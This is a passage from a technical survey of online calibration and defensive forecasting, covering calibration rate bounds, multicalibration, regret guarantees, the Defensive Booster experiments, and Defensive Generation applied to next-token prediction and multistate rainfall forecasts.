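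Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) then lowered the upper bound in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They changed the game so that the first player can reuse emptied cells and the second chooses which removable signs to remove. They showed that if the second player has a strategy that keeps the number of surviving signs on $n$ cells after $n$ rounds to the order of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, then that strategy yields a forecaster with an error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

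Their strategy divides the board in half and treats each half as a smaller game. When a sign in the right half erases many minuses in the left half, the player can then place more minuses on the right, and so leaves fewer pluses there. This saves a constant factor each time the board doubles, which is enough to lower the exponent, though they did not calculate by how much.

Dagan and colleagues also raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$. Their Reality draws the outcomes without using the forecasts, and every forecaster still has an expected error of at least that order.

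*Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with a rate below $T^{2/3}$. The earlier proof relied on the minimax theorem, which shows that a forecasting strategy exists but gives no efficient way to compute it. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) simplifies the strategy for the board game and obtains the first explicit exponent, 0.66294.

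The improvement over $\tfrac23$ matters for theory rather than practice. Ignoring constants, it lowers the bound by about 5% after a million rounds and would halve it only after about $10^{81}$. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is much larger than this improvement. Again ignoring constants, the bounds imply that reaching an average error of 0.01 takes between about 24,000 and 860,000 rounds.

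### Multicalibration is harder

For multicalibration, which requires calibration within groups, known algorithms achieve an error of order $T^{2/3}$, up to factors that grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds and groups. In January 2026, Collina and colleagues proved in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder than plain calibration.

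Their construction makes dishonesty expensive. The context $x_t$ is the true chance of rain, so Forecaster knows it. It cycles through a grid of values between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ with steps of $1/m$, where $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, and Reality draws each outcome independently with that probability. Every forecast falls into one of three groups, depending on a small margin $\eta$ of order $T^{-1/3}$:

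- overshoots, which are at least $\eta$ above $x_t$;
- undershoots, which are at least $\eta$ below $x_t$;
- honest forecasts, which are within $\eta$ of $x_t$.

Each overshoot by Forecaster has an expected error of at least $\eta$ in size, always with the same sign, so overshoots cannot offset one another. Undershoots could offset them, but they count in a different group. If a fixed share of all forecasts are dishonest, the error in one of these two groups is of order $\eta T = T^{2/3}$.

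If most forecasts are honest, chance errors accumulate instead. The margin is small compared with the grid steps, so honest forecasts for different contexts never share a value and their errors cannot cancel. Over a million rounds with $m=100$, each of the 51 contexts occurs about 19,600 times. Even with perfect forecasts, the number of wet days in each context typically differs from its expected value by more than 50, and these differences add up to about 2,700. The total is generally of order $\sqrt{mT}$, which is again $T^{2/3}$.

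These three groups do not overlap, so the difficulty comes from letting membership depend on the forecast, not from complicated groups. With a fixed number of groups whose membership depends only on the context, Forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each combination of groups and get the same rate as for plain calibration. Collina and colleagues show that even groups that depend only on the context force an error of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, once their number grows like the cube of $\log T$.

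### Easier sequences

Most weather data are not adversarial. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer rounds when the data are simple and does not require knowing in advance whether they are.

Their forecaster starts with a single interval from 0 to 1. Each round, it picks one of its current intervals at random and announces the midpoint. After using an interval of width $w$ about $L/w^2$ times, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor, it splits the interval in half. Before then, chance errors outweigh the error from using a coarse value, so a finer grid would not help. Over a million rounds without groups, $L$ is about 15, so the first split comes after about 15 rounds, and an interval of width $\tfrac18$ is split after about 950 uses.

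If the chance of rain never changes, intervals far from it soon show a clear error, and the forecaster stops using them before they split. The grid therefore becomes fine only near the true chance, and the calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. If the chance of rain is constant within each of $J$ periods but changes between them, the error is of order $\sqrt{JT}$. Whatever the data, the error is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, again up to logarithmic factors. With four periods in a million rounds, $\sqrt{JT}$ is 2,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

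In practice, someone often already has a forecaster and wants to calibrate it without making it much less accurate. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that bringing the average calibration error down to $\epsilon$ while adding no more than $\epsilon^2$ to the average squared error takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ rounds, and that no method can improve on that order. The faster rates that Dagan and colleagues proved for plain calibration are therefore impossible when the method must also preserve an existing forecaster's score.

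## From passed tests to accurate forecasts and good decisions

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless, like a constant 50% chance of rain in the climate where wet and dry days alternate. People who act on forecasts care about regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the rule in a comparison class that turns out best in hindsight. Passing a few further tests guarantees low regret, and the choice of tests depends on the loss function and the comparison class.

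### Three steps to a regret bound

Suppose someone chooses an action $a$ each evening and suffers a loss $\ell(a,y)$ that depends on the next day's weather $y$. Carrying an umbrella might bring a loss of 1 in any weather, while leaving it at home brings a loss of 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If rain has probability $p$, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of $4p$, so carrying it has the smaller expected loss when $p$ exceeds $\tfrac14$. Let $\pi(p)$ be the action with the smallest expected loss when rain has probability $p$.

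The decision maker treats every forecast as the true probability and chooses $\pi(p_t)$. Let $\ell(a,p)=p\,\ell(a,1)+(1-p)\,\ell(a,0)$ be the simulated loss, meaning the expected loss for an outcome drawn from the forecast. As in the proof for outcome indistinguishability, the real loss differs from it by a forecast error times a weight:

$$\ell(a,y)-\ell(a,p)=(y-p)\,d(a),\qquad d(a)=\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0).$$

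The extra loss $d(a)$ from action $a$ on a wet day is 4 for leaving the umbrella and 0 for carrying it. A test can keep the sum of these differences small.

Let $h$ be a rival rule that picks an action from the context alone. Suppose the weighted sum of errors is at most $R_1$ in size for the test $d(\pi(p))$ and at most $R_2$ for the test $d(h(x))$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_t \ell(\pi(p_t),y_t) &\le \sum_t \ell(\pi(p_t),p_t)+R_1\\
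&\le \sum_t \ell(h(x_t),p_t)+R_1\\
&\le \sum_t \ell(h(x_t),y_t)+R_1+R_2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The first line replaces the real loss of the chosen actions with their simulated loss. The second line holds because $\pi(p_t)$ has the smallest simulated loss of all actions, including the rival's. The third line replaces the rival's simulated loss with its real loss. So the regret is at most $R_1+R_2$, even if the forecasts are far from the true probabilities.

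If the rivals are fixed actions, such as always carrying the umbrella, Forecaster needs only two features: $d(\pi(p))$ and a constant $B$, the largest size of $d(a)$. Perdomo and Recht show that the total regret is at most $2B\sqrt{2T}$. In the umbrella example, $B=4$, so the average regret over 10,000 days is at most about 0.11 per day.

*Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* (Vovk, 2005) presents an early version of the argument as a general recipe. One finds a strategy that would reach the goal if the true probabilities were known, identifies the law of probability that the proof relies on (here, the law of large numbers), and feeds the strategy forecasts that obey this law by construction. Vovk also points out that the forecasts need calibration and resolution only separately, not jointly. In an earlier example, forecasts of 30% and 70% passed both kinds of test but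 were wrong for every combination of forecast and odd or even day. Their Brier score of 0.21 still beats the 0.25 of the best rule that uses only whether the day is odd or even, though correcting the four combinations would lower their score to 0.20.

The comparison with a rival assumes that the outcomes would have been the same if the decision maker had taken the rival's actions. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for a central bank, whose decisions affect the economy. Vovk therefore limits the interpretation to "small" decision makers, although the inequality holds for every decision maker.

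### Yes-or-no decisions

The umbrella rule jumps at $p=\tfrac14$, where $d(\pi(p))$ drops from 4 to 0, so the root-finding theorem does not apply directly. The previous section showed that such a jump can leave a person with the umbrella on every dry day and without it on every wet one.

Vovk solves this by adding a second number $q$ to the forecast. If $p$ is exactly at the threshold, the decision maker carries the umbrella with probability $q$; otherwise $q$ has no effect. Forecaster can search along a path on which $p$ rises from 0 to $\tfrac14$, stays there while $q$ goes from 0 to 1, and then rises to 1. Along this path the expected value of $d$ falls gradually from 4 to 0, so the stake is continuous and a safe forecast exists. The regret bound then holds for the expected loss. The decision maker randomizes only to break ties, which Vovk expects to be rare in practice.

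### Squared error and linear rules

For the Brier score, the best action is to announce the forecast itself, so $\pi(p)=p$ and $d(p)=1-2p$. Suppose the rivals are linear rules $h=w\cdot x$. Perdomo and Recht use the features $(1,p,x)$ and obtain a regret of order $\sqrt T$ from the three steps. Expanding a square gives the same result more directly:

$$(y-p)^2-(y-h)^2=2(y-p)\,h-2(y-p)\,p-(h-p)^2 .$$

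Summed over all rounds, the first term on the right is small if the errors pass the tests based on $x$, and the second is small if they pass the test $f=p$. The last term is never positive. If $x$ and $w$ have length at most 1, using the features $(p,x)$ keeps the regret to at most $4\sqrt T$, which is 0.04 per round when $T=10{,}000$.

Both kinds of test are necessary. In the alternating climate, the constant forecast of 50% fails only the test of odd against even days. The forecaster who repeats the last outcome passes the test with constant weight but fails the test with weight $p$, because the sum of $p(y-p)$ falls to about $-T/2$.

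Because of the last term, forecasts can also beat every rule in the comparison class. If they pass both kinds of test but differ from the best linear rule, their score is better than that rule's by about the average of $(h-p)^2$.

Standard online gradient descent, which adjusts $w$ a little after each error, has a similar guarantee for linear rules. But Perdomo and Recht note that it is less obvious how to add another guarantee to such methods, whereas a defensive forecaster only has to add a kernel.

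### One forecast for many loss functions

A weather service has many users, and rain harms a farmer differently than it harms a street vendor. Omniprediction means issuing one forecast that every user can use to choose actions with low regret under their own loss function. Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 for data from a fixed distribution, and others later extended it to arbitrary sequences.

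The three steps apply to each user separately, so Forecaster only has to combine the users' features into one vector. Suppose there are $k$ users, each with $d(a)$ between $-1$ and 1, and their rivals are fixed actions. The features are the $k$ functions $d(\pi(p))$, one per user, and a constant. The feature vector has length at most $\sqrt{k+1}$, so every user's regret is at most $2\sqrt{(k+1)T}$. This bound is about $2.8\sqrt T$ for one user and $10\sqrt T$ for 24 users.

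Forecaster may not need a list of users. If $d(\pi(p))$ changes gradually with the forecast, smooth calibration covers both it and the fixed actions. Smoothly calibrated forecasts therefore give every such user low regret against fixed actions, including users Forecaster doesn't know about.

Rivals that use the context require additional tests, but the same tests sometimes work for more than one loss function. Under the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, $d(h)=\ln\frac{1-h}{h}$. Tests based on $x$ therefore cover logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds is linear in $x$. They also cover linear rules under the Brier score. The log loss is unbounded, but Vovk can handle it with the K29\* stake because $p(1-p)\bigl(\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\bigr)^2$ never exceeds 0.44.

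### Expert advice

Sometimes the rivals are a list of $N$ experts, who may be people, models or formulas, with forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_N$ in each round. Vovk proved in 2007 that a defensive forecaster can compete with the best of them, and Perdomo and Recht give a simple algorithm. It keeps track of

$$V=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\bigl(2\,(\text{Forecaster's total squared error}-\text{expert } j\text{'s})\bigr),$$

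which starts at $N$. If $V$ never rises, no single term can exceed $N$. Forecaster's total squared error is then at most $\tfrac12\ln N$ above the best expert's, and the average excess is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{2T}.$$

For 100 experts and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.0023.

To keep $V$ from rising, let $w_j$ be expert $j$'s current share of $V$. A forecast $p$ followed by an outcome $y$ multiplies $V$ by

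$$g_y(p)=\sum_j w_j\exp\bigl(2(y-p)^2-2(y-f_j)^2\bigr).$$

Suppose for a moment that it rains with probability $p$. The exponent for expert $j$ then has mean $-2(p-f_j)^2$, and its two possible values differ by $4|p-f_j|$. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of the exponential by $\exp(\text{mean}+\text{difference}^2/8)$. The two parts cancel exactly, so the average is at most 1 for each expert, and therefore

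$$p\,g_1(p)+(1-p)\,g_0(p)\le 1 .$$

Forecaster looks for a $p$ at which $g_1(p)=g_0(p)$. Both are then at most 1, so $V$ cannot rise whatever the weather. If $g_1$ is larger than $g_0$ for every $p$, Forecaster announces 1, where the inequality reduces to $g_1(1)\le1$. If $g_0$ is always larger, Forecaster announces 0.

When the experts announce their forecasts first, the equation has the solution

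$$p=\frac12+\frac14\ln\frac{\sum_j w_j e^{-2(1-f_j)^2}}{\sum_j w_j e^{-2f_j^2}} .$$

If two equally weighted experts say 90% and 40%, Forecaster announces 61.6%, and $V$ drops from 2 to 1.97 whether or not the event happens. For the log loss, the same method uses a factor of 1 instead of 2 in the exponent. The forecast is then the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, and the average excess is at most $\ln(N)/T$.

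The experts may also revise their advice after seeing the forecast. The inequality holds at each value of $p$ separately, so $f_j$ can be any continuous function of $p$. Forecaster then needs bisection instead of the formula, but the bound stays the same. For example, one of these "second-guessing" experts might always move the forecast a tenth of the way towards 50%. This expert would predict better than Forecaster if the forecasts were overconfident, so the bound limits how overconfident they can be.

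Second-guessing experts can in fact stand in for tests. An expert who announces $p+\epsilon\,g(x,p)$ improves on Forecaster's total squared error by

$$2\epsilon\sum_t g(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)-\epsilon^2\sum_t g(x_t,p_t)^2 ,$$

which cannot exceed $\tfrac12\ln N$. If $g$ lies between $-1$ and 1, choosing $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ limits the weighted sum of errors to $\sqrt{T\ln(N)/2}$. With 1,000 tests, an expert for each direction of error and 10,000 rounds, this is 195, or about 0.02 per round. The number of tests enters only through its logarithm.

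### The Defensive Booster

Noarov and Roth apply defensive forecasting to boosting, which turns many weak prediction rules into an accurate predictor. Their Defensive Booster has the guarantees of both online gradient boosting and weak-to-strong boosting. Online gradient boosting matches the Brier score of the best weighted combination of the rules on every sequence, but that combination may predict poorly. Weak-to-strong boosting drives the classification error to zero if the rules keep a small advantage over guessing, but guarantees little otherwise.

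The method uses the two tests from the squared-error identity, which require the errors to be nearly uncorrelated with every weak rule and with the forecast itself. The weak rules take values between $-1$ and 1, and the forecast is rescaled to $\mu=2p-1$. In each round, a single online learner, designed to match the errors as well as the best weak rule does, supplies a value $\hat h$. A number $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1 tracks how the errors correlate with the forecasts, and two weights $a$ and $b$ balance the tests. The stake $a\hat h+b\theta\mu$ is linear in $\mu$, so finding its root takes one division. The weighted sums of errors stay below a constant times the square root of the total squared error, plus another constant, so the bounds tighten as the forecasts improve.

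The first guarantee follows from the identity. If the absolute values of a combination's coefficients sum to at most $\Lambda$, the Defensive Booster's Brier score exceeds that combination's by at most order $\Lambda/\sqrt T$. If some combination is perfect, the excess is only of order $1/T$.

The weak-to-strong guarantee assumes that, however the rounds are weighted, some weak rule has an edge of at least $\gamma$. Each weight must be between 0 and 1, and the weights must average at least $\rho$. For a yes-or-no rule, an edge of at least $\gamma$ means a weighted error rate of at most $(1-\gamma)/2$. An edge of 0.16, for example, means a weighted accuracy of 58%.

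To see why this forces the error down, weight each round by the size of its forecast error, $w_t=|y_t-p_t|$, and code rain as $\sigma_t=1$ and a dry day as $\sigma_t=-1$. Then $w_t\sigma_t=y_t-p_t$, and

$$\sum_t w_t\sigma_t h(x_t)=\sum_t (y_t-p_t)\,h(x_t).$$

The left side measures a weak rule's edge under these weights, and the test keeps the right side small. If the average error stayed large, the weights would satisfy the requirement on $\rho$ but no rule would have an edge, which contradicts the condition. Noarov and Roth show that if the condition holds for $\rho$ of order $\epsilon$, the average error falls to $\epsilon$ after $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ rounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

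Neither proof uses calibration, which no forecaster can guarantee at the $\sqrt T$ rate. The experiments measure Brier scores and classification errors but not calibration, so a user who needs events forecast at 70% to happen about 70% of the time should add tests for calibration.

One artificial data stream shows the difference between the guarantees. It has 100 useful yes-or-no rules, mixed in with their opposites. In half the rounds all 100 are right, and in the other half only 58 are. No fixed linear combination of the rules can have a Brier score below 0.086, yet the Defensive Booster reached 0.0018 over 3,000 rounds. On a stream where 35% of the outcomes were coin flips, it scored 0.1965, just behind gradient boosting at 0.1933. It lost more clearly to an ordinary online classifier without boosting, 0.0119 to 0.0065, on a stream where a single rule was always right but hidden among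 199 random ones.

The real data streams concern whether bank customers take out a deposit, whether electricity prices rise, whether flights are delayed and whether an office is occupied. They have between 20,560 and 539,383 rounds, which the methods processed in the recorded order. The baselines include two single learners without boosting, four boosting methods with 100 learners each, and an aggregator that runs all four and weights their forecasts by past performance. The table gives Brier scores, which put Online BBM and the single classifier at a disadvantage because they output only 0 or 1.

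| Method | Learners | Bank | Electricity | Airlines | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant forecast | – | 0.100 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.178 |
| Single regression learner | 1 | 0.0845 | 0.1957 | 0.2190 | 0.0396 |
| Single classifier | 1 | 0.1091 | 0.3669 | 0.3901 | 0.0961 |
| Online gradient boosting | 100 | 0.0791 | 0.1516 | 0.2094 | 0.0159 |
| Online BBM | 100 | 0.1026 | 0.2010 | 0.3411 | 0.0138 |
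| AdaBoost.OL | 100 | 0.1046 | 0.1007 | 0.3417 | 0.0103 |
| OSBoost | 100 | 0.1679 | 0.1167 | 0.2354 | 0.0406 |
| Aggregator | 400 | 0.0790 | 0.1006 | 0.2094 | 0.0101 |
| Defensive Booster | 1 | 0.0800 | 0.0772 | 0.2094 | 0.0071 |
| Defensive Booster, interval variant | 16–20 | 0.0807 | 0.0644 | 0.2066 | 0.0069 |

The basic Defensive Booster clearly won on Electricity and Occupancy, tied with gradient boosting and the aggregator on Airlines, and lost to both by about 0.001 on Bank. AdaBoost.OL also made slightly fewer classification errors on Electricity, 10.2% against the Defensive Booster's 10.8%. Noarov and Roth did not tune any method to individual streams, which might have favored their own method because it has few settings to tune. But when they varied the baselines' main settings from a quarter to four times their original values on Electricity and Occupancy, the Defensive Booster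 always had the lowest Brier score.

The methods differ more in speed than in accuracy. The Defensive Booster took about 15 microseconds per round, and the 100-learner methods took 20 to 66 times as long across the artificial and real streams.

The Brier guarantee also holds for numerical outcomes within known limits. The Defensive Booster's forecasts had a lower mean squared error than those of gradient boosting with 100 learners, by 18% for household energy use, 29% for bicycle rentals and 17% for motorway traffic. For bicycles, the root mean squared error was 73 rentals per hour, compared with 87 for gradient boosting.

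### Choosing the comparison class

Low regret guarantees only that a forecaster does about as well as the best rule in the comparison class. If the best of 100 experts has a Brier score of 0.25, a forecaster can also score 0.25 and still satisfy the bound. Perdomo and Recht stress that nobody can guarantee in advance that the class contains a rule that fits the data.

Forecaster can enlarge the class, and with expert advice this weakens the guarantee only slightly. Over 1,000 rounds, increasing the number of experts to a million raises the bound on the average excess from 0.0023 to 0.0069. An organization that already has a good model can therefore add it as another expert and be sure of doing almost as well as that model.

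Kernels allow far larger classes of rules. In his 2006 lecture, Vovk proves that a forecaster can eventually do as well as every continuous rule if the contexts and outcomes stay within some bounded region and the loss is convex in the prediction. The bound on how far the forecaster can trail a rule after a finite number of rounds grows with the rule's norm, so a complicated rule may stay ahead for a long time.

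Including every discontinuous rule is impossible. Vovk gives an example in which the context is a single number and Reality always picks the outcome that makes the prediction wrong. The next context is higher after a dry day and lower after a wet one, and each move is a third as long as the one before. The contexts approach a limit, with all the dry days below it and all the wet days above. A rule that jumps at this limit is right every time, but nobody could have known the limit beforehand.

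A single rule may also fit poorly because conditions change. The interval variant of the Defensive Booster competes on every stretch of consecutive rounds with the best combination for that stretch, but takes about six times as long to run as the basic version. On five streams of mosquito recordings with known shifts in the data, it lowered the Brier score on four and raised it by 0.001 on the fifth. After abrupt shifts, for example, the score fell from 0.131 to 0.120.

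When the error stays high, the weights $|y_t-p_t|$ help the designer decide what to try next. On the stream with 35% coin flips, the average error remained at 0.39 while the edge of the best weak rule under these weights shrank towards zero. The designer can conclude that the existing rules can do little more to improve the forecasts on the rounds with large errors. The designer cannot tell from the weights whether the outcomes are random, as they were here, or depend on information that the rules do not use.

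## Outcomes beyond yes and no: categories, quantities and text

Many forecasts concern more than one yes-or-no event, such as whether tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy, or how much rain will fall in each of fifty places. Forecaster then announces a vector $p$, and the outcome $y$ is also a vector. For three kinds of weather, the forecast might be $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and a snowy day is $(0,0,1)$. Skeptic trades in one market for each component. The stake $S(p)$ lists the number of tickets in each market, and Skeptic gains $S(p)\cdot(y-p)$.

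### From a root to a distribution

Forecaster can find a safe price by bisection when there is a single market. This method does not extend to several markets, because the stake in each can depend on the prices in all the others, and there is no left or right half to discard.

A safe forecast still exists if $S$ is continuous. The proof shifts each forecast $p$ by $S(p)$ and, if the result is not a possible forecast, moves it to the nearest one that is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this leaves some forecast unchanged. The stake there does not point toward any possible outcome, so Skeptic cannot gain. But the theorem gives no method for finding this forecast, and the search can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even if $S$ is linear.

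Forecaster can avoid the search by randomizing. The task is then to find a probability distribution over forecasts for which

$$\mathbb E\,[\,S(p)\cdot(y-p)\,]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every possible outcome } y .$$

This is called an expected variational inequality. Skeptic may gain at some of the forecasts as long as losses at the others offset the gains to within $\varepsilon$. The stake may even be a discontinuous function of the forecast. As in the earlier randomized methods, the draw must stay secret until Reality has chosen $y$. Foster and Hart's calibrated forecaster, who announced 40% with probability $\tfrac14$ and 50% with probability $\tfrac34$, solved an inequality of this kind with $\varepsilon=0.075$.

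### Finding the distribution by repeated play

*Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) describes a way to compute such a distribution with any algorithm that guarantees low regret. Before each announcement, Forecaster plays a practice game in which the algorithm proposes forecasts $p_1,\dots,p_K$ one after another. The proposal $p_k$ earns $S(p_k)\cdot p_k$, and a fixed alternative $z$ would have earned $S(p_k)\cdot z$. The regret against $z$ is therefore

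$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}S(p_k)\cdot(z-p_k).$$

The same sum is Skeptic's total gain from trading once at each of the $K$ forecasts when the outcome is $z$. Low regret means that the sum divided by $K$ is small for every $z$. So if Forecaster picks one of the $K$ forecasts uniformly at random, Skeptic's expected gain is small for every outcome.

Gradient ascent is one suitable algorithm. It moves from $p_k$ to $p_k+\eta S(p_k)$, or to the nearest possible forecast if that point is not a possible forecast. This raises the price of whatever Skeptic wants to buy. If no stake is longer than $B$ and no two forecasts are more than $D$ apart, $(BD/\varepsilon)^2$ proposals are enough with a well-chosen step size $\eta$.

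The earlier Skeptic buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price, so no single price is safe. Starting at 0.5 with $\eta=0.02$, gradient ascent alternates between 0.5 and 0.48. If Forecaster chooses between these two prices with equal probability, Skeptic's expected gain is $\tfrac12(0.52)-\tfrac12(0.50)=0.01$ if it rains and $-\tfrac12(0.48)+\tfrac12(0.50)=0.01$ if it is dry, and both gains are proportional to the step size $\eta$.

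### Defensive Generation

*Defensive Generation* (Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, February 2026) uses these inequalities to extend K29 to other kinds of outcomes. The designer supplies the set of possible outcomes, a kernel, and a list of statistics $s(y)$. These statistics are the numbers that the tests may use, computed from an outcome $y$. In each round, the algorithm receives the context $x_t$ and takes three steps.

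1. It forms the K29 stake, a kernel-weighted sum of the past errors $s(y_i)-p_i$. The errors are now vectors and the kernel's values are matrices.
2. It solves the expected variational inequality for this stake and draws a forecast $p_t$ of the statistics.
3. It outputs a probability distribution $\mu_t$ over outcomes whose average statistics equal $p_t$.

Reality then reveals $y_t$. The guarantee is outcome indistinguishability for tests of the form $f(x,p,y)=h(x,p)\cdot s(y)$, where $h$ belongs to the kernel's function space. The test's total score on the real outcomes differs from its expected total on outcomes drawn from $\mu_t$ by at most

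$$\|h\|\sqrt{2D^2G\,T},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two possible vectors of statistics and $G$ is the largest size of the kernel. Both totals are averages over Forecaster's own random draws.

The proof repeats the one for the $M\sqrt T$ bound. The squared length of the total error grows in each round by at most $D^2G$, plus twice the error $\varepsilon$ in solving the inequality. Solving each inequality to within $\tfrac12D^2G$ is therefore accurate enough. (The paper allows an error of $D^2G$, which would put a 3 under the root instead of a 2.)

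The meaning of the guarantee depends on the statistics. For categories, $s(y)$ marks which category occurred, so its average is the list of probabilities. Tests can then depend on the whole announced distribution, and every test can be written in the form $h\cdot s$, because a test assigns a score to each category.

For a number $y$ between $-1$ and 1, the statistics are its powers $y, y^2, y^3$ and so on, up to a degree $d$ fixed in advance. Their averages are the first $d$ moments of the distribution, and the first two determine the mean and variance. Distributions with the same first $d$ moments can still be very different. Suppose one forecast gives probability $\tfrac12$ to each of $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and another gives $\tfrac34$ to 0 and $\tfrac18$ to each of $-1$ and 1. They have the same first three moments, but only the second gives any probability to the extreme values $-1$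 and 1. Their fourth moments differ, so a test needs $d \ge 4$ to distinguish them.

The paper applies this to students' exam scores. If the context consists of $n$ yes-or-no facts about each student, the forecast moments match the real ones within every subgroup that a decision tree of depth $r$ can pick out. The bound on the total gap grows like $n^r\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of students. With 20 facts and a depth of 3, $n^r$ is 8,000, so ignoring the other factors, the bound on the average gap falls below 1 only after 64 million students. With fewer students, the bound adds no information, because scores in the example range from 0 to 1 and the average gap can never exceed 1.

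### Forecasting the next word

Language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. In the paper's example, the context $x_t$ is all the text so far, and $y_t$ marks the next token in the vocabulary. A fixed neural network turns the context into a vector $\Phi(x_t)$, called an embedding. The tests are the functions $h(x)=W^{\top}\Phi(x)$, where the matrix $W$ gives every token a score that is linear in the embedding. Defensive Generation guarantees that

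$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,[\,h(x_t)\cdot(y_t-\mu_t)\,]\right|\le 4\,\|h\|\sqrt{\frac GT},$$

where $\|h\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$, and $G$ is the largest squared length of an embedding. If both are 1, the average gap after a million tokens is at most $4/1000=0.004$. The size of the vocabulary does not appear in the bound.

The 0.004 bound is less informative for individual words. A test can follow a single word by setting all but one entry of $W$ to zero. If the word makes up one token in 10,000, a model that never predicts it has a gap of at most 0.0001 on this test, far below 0.004. Lowering the bound to 0.0001 takes 1.6 billion tokens.

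The forecasts also depend heavily on the embedding. If $\Phi$ were constant, a model could pass every test by giving all the probability to the token it has just seen. Its errors would cancel in pairs, as they do for the forecaster who repeats yesterday's weather, but a token drawn from its forecast would hardly ever match the next one. An embedding that records the latest token would rule out this model, but the tests can still miss patterns that are not linear in the embedding.

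A small gap also doesn't make the text true. If a false sentence appears often in the source, forecasts that match its frequency will often reproduce it. The guarantee covers only forecasts that follow real text. It doesn't apply when a model writes a paragraph by treating its own tokens as context, because Reality no longer supplies the next token.

### Rain in fifty states

Separate rainfall forecasts for the fifty US states can each be good and still give a poor idea of how much rain will fall in total, because storms cross state lines. A joint distribution also has to describe which states tend to get rain together. In the paper's second main example, $y_t$ lists the rainfall in all fifty states, scaled so that the vector's length is at most 1. The statistics are the fifty amounts and all their pairwise products, so $p_t$ describes means and covariances.

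The tests compare these with the real weather in three ways. Errors in each state's mean rainfall must be nearly uncorrelated with every linear function of the context, such as air pressure or season. The same must hold for errors in the product of any two states' rainfall, which detects a model that treats rainfall in Massachusetts and Rhode Island as independent. Errors in the means must also be nearly uncorrelated with the forecast means.

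The algorithm then constructs a distribution with the required means and covariances. It starts from the mean vector and moves both ways along each of fifty perpendicular directions until the vector has length 1. It then puts suitable weights on these 100 points and the mean.

Suppose there are only two states, each with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and their rainfall is perfectly correlated. The construction gives about 90% of the probability to the mean, $(0.3, 0.3)$, 7% to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and 3% to $(-0.71,-0.71)$. Negative rainfall is impossible, but the distribution passes these tests because its means and covariances are exactly right. Simulating floods or droughts from such a distribution would require further tests.

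The worst-case bound is also weak at this scale. If the context vectors have length at most 1, the average gap for a test of unit norm is at most $4\sqrt{3/T}$, or 0.11 after ten years of daily forecasts. By comparison, the product of two states' rainfall is at most 0.02 on a day with equal rain everywhere. The bound would take 12 million days, about 33,000 years, to fall to a tenth of that product, 0.002, although the actual gaps may shrink much sooner.

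### Exact calibration in many dimensions

All these tests are gradual or few in number, and the average gap falls like $1/\sqrt T$. Binned calibration checks every announced vector separately and takes much longer to achieve. For ten cities and forecasts in steps of 10%, there are $11^{10}$ possible vectors, about 26 billion, and a method that spreads its forecasts over the whole grid needs many rounds at each vector. In general, grid methods need $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ rounds to reach an average error of $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions.

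Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, showed that Forecaster does not need a grid when the outcome is one of $d$ categories. Peng's forecaster picks at random among sub-forecasters, each of which announces the frequencies of the outcomes over a recent stretch of a different length. A sub-forecaster does badly if the frequencies keep changing from one stretch to the next, but then the outcomes within each stretch are more predictable (have lower entropy) than the outcomes overall. Entropy cannot keep falling as the stretches get shorter, so the sub-forecasters' average error is small. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, extended the approach to other sets of forecasts and other measures of error.

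The best current bounds come from an even simpler method in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026). After each round, Forecaster stores an average of all outcomes so far, with weights proportional to $1,\tfrac13,\tfrac15,\dots$ from the newest to the oldest. The next forecast is one of the stored averages, drawn at random with the same weights. Suppose it rains only in the first of two cities on day 1 and in both on day 2. The stored averages are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.75)$, and the forecast for day 3 is $(1,0.75)$ with probability $\tfrac34$ and $(1,0)$ with probability $\tfrac14$. Each stored average summarizes the outcomes up to a certain day, and Forecaster announces it only on later days, so it causes an error only to the extent that the earlier and later outcomes differ.

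The table gives the number of rounds sufficient to reach an average error of $\varepsilon$ with $d$ categories. The last column uses $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, with the unknown constants in the exponents set to 1.

| Method | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ | $10^{50{,}000}$ |
| Peng; Fishelson and colleagues | $d^{\,O(\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ | $10^{1{,}082}$ |
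| Fishelson and Mohri | $d^{\,O(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $10^{47}$ |

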